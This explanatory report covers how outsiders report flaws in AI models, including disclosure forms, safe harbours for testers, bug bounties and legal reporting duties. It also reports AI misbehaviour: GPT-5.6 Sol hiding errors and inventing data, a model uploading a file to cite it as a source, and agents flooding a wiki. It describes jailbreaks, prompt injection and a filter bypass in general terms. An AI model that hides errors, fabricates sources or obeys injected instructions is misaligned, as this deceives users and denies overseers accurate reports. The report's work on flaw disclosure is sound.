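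In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation, and the number may depend heavily on what counts as an incident. But it concerns whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, a question that METR's terms had excluded, and a court can order a company to produce records that it would not show an invited evaluator.

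## Reporting a flaw from outside: channels, legal protection and duties

Most people who find a flaw in an AI model have neither an embedded evaluator's access nor a court's power to demand records, so they can only tell the developer and hope that somebody acts. In 2025 a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre, a PhD student at MIT, proposed a system for handling these reports, modelled on how software companies deal with security holes. It would include a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that protect people who test in good faith, and a centre that passes each report to every developer it concerns.

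In *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk about the proposal, Longpre says that some people who find a flaw currently tell nobody, because they don't know where or how to report it. Some email one company, and others post on social media so that nobody else can claim the discovery first. If nobody reports the flaw, it stays in place. If only one company gets an email, the others remain unaware of the flaw, and if the report is posted publicly, attackers learn of it at the same time as the developer.

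### What a report should contain

Suppose a pharmacist uses a drug-information app that runs on another company's language model. She notices that when she enters a child's weight in pounds, the app sometimes treats the number as kilograms and recommends more than twice the right dose. If she posts only that the app is dangerous, an engineer has little information for finding the flaw. The standard form would require enough detail for someone else to reproduce the flaw and decide how urgent it is.

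| Item | What the pharmacist might write | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Product, version and date | The app's version number, the model if she knows it, and the day | Testing the same product |
| Session | The conversation's reference number | Finding the original answer in the company's records |
| Steps | In a new chat, ask for a painkiller dose for a child of 44 lb | Repeating the test |
| Result | 14 of 40 attempts used 44 kg. None of 40 attempts in kilograms went wrong | Showing how often it happens and pointing to a cause |
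| Rule broken | The app's promise to convert units | Showing why this is a flaw |
| Possible harm | An overdose in a small child | Deciding what to fix first |

The 40 attempts put the true error rate between about 20% and 50%, so the engineer can expect to reproduce the error in a handful of tries. No errors appeared with kilograms. A rarer error could still exist there, but the difference between the two units strongly suggests where to look.

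Longpre argues for outside reports because they come from lawyers, doctors and speakers of languages in which the company's own testers may not be fluent. Such people are good at recognising flaws, but most have never written a technical report. At DEF CON in 2024, judges sent back most first attempts at a report, even though the participants were hackers. A form with clear questions should help the pharmacist more than it would help the hackers, though she still has to find time for 80 test conversations.

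### One flaw, several developers

The company that made the app did not train the model, so the pharmacist's report may have to go further than she realises, to the model's developer. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, is a real example. According to Fast Company, Reddit users discovered in late 2025 that it ran on Anthropic's Claude behind a simple keyword filter, and claimed they could get past the filter and use Claude for free. A customer who reports a bad answer from Rufus cannot tell whether the fault is in the filter, in Claude or in both.

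The same flaw can appear in competitors' models, because developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. Longpre gives the example of a universal jailbreak, a prompt that gets past safeguards on many kinds of request, which might work on models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If someone planted false or malicious material in training data, the supplier of that data would also need to know, and so would companies such as Cursor and Perplexity that build products on other developers' models.

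Software security has had coordination centres for this purpose since the 1980s. With an AI centre, the pharmacist would not have to work out whom to tell, and the centre could test her prompt on other models before alerting anyone. But its large collection of working attacks would make it a target for thieves, and competing companies would have to trust it with their weaknesses. When Longpre gave his talk, he and his colleagues had not yet built the system.

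### Where software security is a poor guide

Unlike most security holes, which work reliably once someone knows how to use them, a flaw in a model may appear on one attempt and not the next, so a developer has to decide how often it must occur before it counts. OpenAI (2026) requires prompt injection attacks reported to its Safety Bug Bounty to work at least 50% of the time. In these attacks, an attacker hides text on a web page or in an email and a user's AI agent obeys it.

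A threshold like this is hard to apply with only a few attempts. In ten attempts, an attack that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times. An attack that works half the time has a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. With 100 attempts, the weaker attack would meet the threshold only about 3% of the time. The threshold is also a poor measure of harm. If 10,000 agents visit a web page with an attack that works one time in ten, the attacker hijacks about 1,000 of them.

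People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. A double dose is clearly one, but the DEF CON judges could not agree whether calling doctors more valuable insulted everyone else, and psychiatrists disagreed over which answers were safe. Asking reporters to name the rule an answer breaks makes such disputes easier to settle, because the developer wrote the rule. This does not help when the developer has no rule on the subject or wants the behaviour, as Virginia alleges of Grok's "spicy mode".

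Finally, a repair to a model may not last. The developer of the dosing app might add an instruction to convert pounds, but it could fail when a parent writes "3 stone" or disappear when the company switches to a new model. Engineers can usually check that a fix to ordinary code stays in place, but even those fixes can fail. In August 2025, Anthropic removed an old workaround and exposed the deeper bug behind it. The best protection is to turn each accepted report into a permanent test, worded several ways, that every later version must pass.

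### Faked screenshots

A report can also be false. In spring 2026, posts on LinkedIn and Instagram claimed that people had persuaded McDonald's customer-service chatbot to fix computer programs, so nobody needed to pay for Claude. Fast Company reports that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. On X, Grok summarised the story as news and reported that it had 1.6 million views. A similar claim about Pepper, Chipotle's chatbot, had spread in March.

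Chipotle's denial is stronger than McDonald's. A named spokesperson, Sally Evans, told the trade publication CIO that the post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could write code. The McDonald's denial came from an unnamed source, who told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the company believed the images were fraudulent. This account is probably right, but outsiders can't check it.

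The stories still appeared in material that looks like expert evidence. Pignati (2026), in *McDonald's Chatbot*, a post on the website of the AI security company NeuralTrust, treated both cases as real and concluded that the weakness was "a systemic industry risk". NeuralTrust sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in that conclusion. A developer or regulator who tallied confirmed incidents from published accounts would have included both fakes.

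A report that sounds absurd may still be true, so absurdity is a poor reason to dismiss it. In 2023 a visitor got the chatbot on a Chevrolet dealer's website to agree to sell a $76,000 car for one dollar. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a discount rule that its chatbot had invented.

The obvious way to check a report is to try the prompt again, but a failure to reproduce the flaw does not prove fraud, because the flaw may appear only occasionally or the company may have quietly fixed it. A session number is better evidence because the company can use it to look up the conversation, but the company may prefer to deny an embarrassing flaw. With the user's permission, an independent centre could ask to see the record and confirm or reject the report without relying on either side's word.

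### The legal risk to testers

Unlike the pharmacist asking about a child's dose, someone who tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison usually breaks a rule. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, pointed out that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of this work, whatever the tester's motive. A company could take the tester to court or close their account without explanation, which might also end their other research on the model.

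The researchers knew of account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect people's anonymity. In the case they describe, an artist showed that the image generator Midjourney had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Buying new accounts can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

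Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. It is uncertain how either law applies to a clever prompt. But when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking, an argument that could worry a researcher with no legal department.

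No one knows how much research this fear has prevented. Longpre et al. relied on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and acknowledge that this left out people who had been too worried to start. Researchers who continued described choosing safer subjects, such as text instead of disturbing images, and sharing results only with a few friends.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to protect anyone who tested in good faith and followed the company's disclosure rules. A company would promise not to sue these testers (a legal safe harbour). It would also try not to penalise their accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake (a technical safe harbour). In return, testers would have to avoid other people's data, promptly report what they found and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

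A tester's protection depends heavily on who decides whether they acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over this in their security programmes. A promise that the company alone interprets gives little protection to a researcher whose results embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or non-profits approve researchers instead, as the University of Michigan had done for access to Meta's social media data, or setting up an independent appeals process.

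OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though the researchers still found its scope unclear. No company can protect researchers from criminal law, so a safe harbour from xAI would not have allowed anyone to test whether Grok would make sexual images of children. Governments would have to permit such tests, under strict conditions.

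### The Copyright Office's refusal

Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201. Every three years the office considers requests to allow particular kinds of lock-breaking. The final rule, in the Federal Register (2024), summarises the request, which was to permit research into biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output from generative AI. Opponents said that the wording was broad enough that it could cover Blu-ray players, and that supporters had not shown which locks researchers would need to bypass.

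The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government adviser within the Commerce Department, disagreed and supported an exemption like the one security researchers already had. It thought that section 1201 did not apply to most of the planned research, but it believed that certain prompts might break the law and found that the uncertainty was discouraging academics.

The Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024. It accepted that the research was important, but found that the researchers' problem was the companies' control over their platforms. An exemption would stop a company from suing under section 1201, but it could not make the company reopen a closed account. Suzy Wilson, an official at the office, said the office was not judging the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's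 *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

The office's reasoning is convincing about accounts, and it shows why the technical safe harbour matters as much as the legal one. It is less reassuring about lawsuits, because a researcher whose prompt might fall under section 1201 still has no exemption, and the decision stands until the next review in 2027.

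### What bounties cover

A bounty pays outsiders to report flaws and usually gives them permission to look for them. Twitter offered one for finding bias in 2021, but AI developers have mostly paid for flaws that resemble security holes or help people make dangerous weapons.

| Programme | What it rewards | Highest advertised reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, from March 2026 | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaked company information and ways around account restrictions | $7,500 |
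| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty, April to June 2026 | One prompt that gets the model to answer all five of a set of dangerous biology questions | $25,000 |
| Anthropic's bounty of May 2025, for selected testers | Universal jailbreaks of its filters against help with weapons | $25,000 |
| Google's AI bounty, from October 2025 | Attacks that make its AI products take harmful actions or leak data | $20,000 before bonuses |

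The figure for OpenAI's general programme comes from SecurityWeek. It adds that a report must describe a serious, consistently reproducible problem and recommend a fix, and that OpenAI decides what to pay. The biology challenge, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), pays more but is narrower. People had to apply, and it covered only one model in one desktop program.

OpenAI's general programme excludes ordinary jailbreaks. The company's examples are a model that uses rude language or repeats information anyone could find with a search engine. Google also excludes jailbreaks and bad content from its bounty and asks people to report them through the product. It is reasonable not to pay for reports of rude language, but these exclusions also cover much of what ordinary users are best placed to notice.

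The pharmacist might still be paid, because OpenAI's announcement says it may reward other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The flaw she found fits that description because the app could be changed to ask for the unit. Sycophancy does not, since nobody outside the company could propose a specific repair. The condition favours flaws that are simple to fix, even though harder ones may affect more people.

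The rules on publication also differ. OpenAI put all prompts, answers and findings from its 2025 biology bounty for GPT-5 under a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is sensible for instructions that work, but the agreement also stops testers from telling the public that the company ignored a warning. The 90-day limit in the safe-harbour proposal would keep the details private for a time and let testers speak later.

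Longpre said in a talk that Google alone had paid researchers $12 million in one year for reporting software flaws. SecurityWeek puts Google's total for 2025 at $17 million. Companies are willing to pay for outside reports when they agree on what counts as a flaw and can fix it.

### Why developers limit scope

The volume of reports is a problem for developers. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users filed a detailed report each week, OpenAI would receive 12,000 reports. Reading them at 15 minutes each would take 3,000 hours, or a full working week for 75 people, not including the time needed to fix anything.

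Many of the 12,000 would describe the same few flaws. Duplicates waste time if they arrive as unstructured complaints with screenshots, but if they state the product, version and prompt in the same format, software can group them. The size of a group then roughly indicates how many people have encountered the flaw. Bounty programmes usually pay only the first reporter, which limits the cost but gives later reporters little reason to add evidence. A small payment for useful confirmations would partly solve this.

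The objection about misuse is more serious. Anyone who reads a published jailbreak can try it until the developer blocks it, and a company may not want to encourage thousands of people to search for more. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects only people who obey the law and follow the confidentiality rules, so it gives criminals no new rights. Strict terms mainly discourage honest testers, because attackers ignore them.

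This answer works better for a legal safe harbour than for a technical one. A court can decide afterwards whether a tester behaved properly, but a company that sees an account asking for nerve agents has to decide at once whether to block it. Longpre and colleagues admit that this is the hard part. Advance approval by a university would help known researchers, but the pharmacist and most other people who find a flaw by accident would not have it.

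### Who has a duty to respond

Bounties and safe harbours are voluntary. The law now requires some reports, but mostly from companies rather than from the people who discover flaws.

| Route | Who may or must report | Who handles the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, public channel | Anyone | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may review it | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
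| California's SB 53, company duty | Developers of the largest models, normally within 15 days | The same office, which must review it | The same summary |
| EU AI Act, complaints | Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act | A national market surveillance authority, which must take complaints into account | No general duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish |
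| OpenAI's misalignment framework | Any OpenAI employee | Senior safety and alignment staff | The cases OpenAI chooses to disclose |

California's law, in force since January 2026, has a channel for public reports, but only of "critical safety incidents". These include injury or death caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

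A wrong dose for one child meets none of these definitions. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it could count only as deception of the developer, and lawyers could dispute that. The pharmacist could send her report to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office would not have to review it.

The European rules cover harm of a more everyday kind. An incident can count as serious if it badly damages someone's health, so if the app put a child in hospital, the model's developer might have to report it. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, will have a similar duty once the rules for those systems take effect.

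The pharmacist can complain to a national authority before anyone is hurt, if she has grounds to think a company has broken the Act. But a factual error is not necessarily a breach, and the authority does not have to tell her what it decides. The company that built her app has a more direct route, because the Act lets businesses that build on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. So she may again depend on the app company to pass on her report.

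### OpenAI's misalignment reports

OpenAI introduced its framework after outsiders exposed an incident it had not disclosed. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers with about 20 edits in the previous ten years. They reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history.

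OpenAI officials had known about the episode. The company said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The European code did not clearly require a report either. It sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

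OpenAI then published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, with six reports of unexpected behaviour. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes to itself during training about hiding errors from the user, and invented historical data to cover them up.

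Under OpenAI's framework for reporting unexpected model behaviour, senior safety and alignment staff decide whether a case needs investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more work within 12. OpenAI promises to publish even when it has not fully explained or fixed the problem, so outside researchers could start looking for the same behaviour in other models much sooner.

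That would be much better than the first batch. OpenAI said the six reports covered the past six months, but The Indian Express dates one incident to October 2025, 11 months before publication. In that incident, a model that could not find a source for its answer uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it.

As OpenAI warns, the reports do not show how common such behaviour is. Its staff choose which incidents to publish, so a year with few reports could mean that the models behaved well, that nobody noticed their misbehaviour or that OpenAI decided not to disclose it. The company says that it will work with other developers, researchers and regulators on more objective criteria, and that it is preparing a way to report incidents to the US government.

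Only employees have the right to flag a case. The researchers who found the wiki posts had to publish their discovery to get an answer. The Business Times notes that OpenAI also acknowledged a break-in at RubyGems, a library of shared software, only after others had reported it. Complex cases, especially those that affect other organisations, follow a slower track with no deadline. The Hugging Face attack would have been one of these cases, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).
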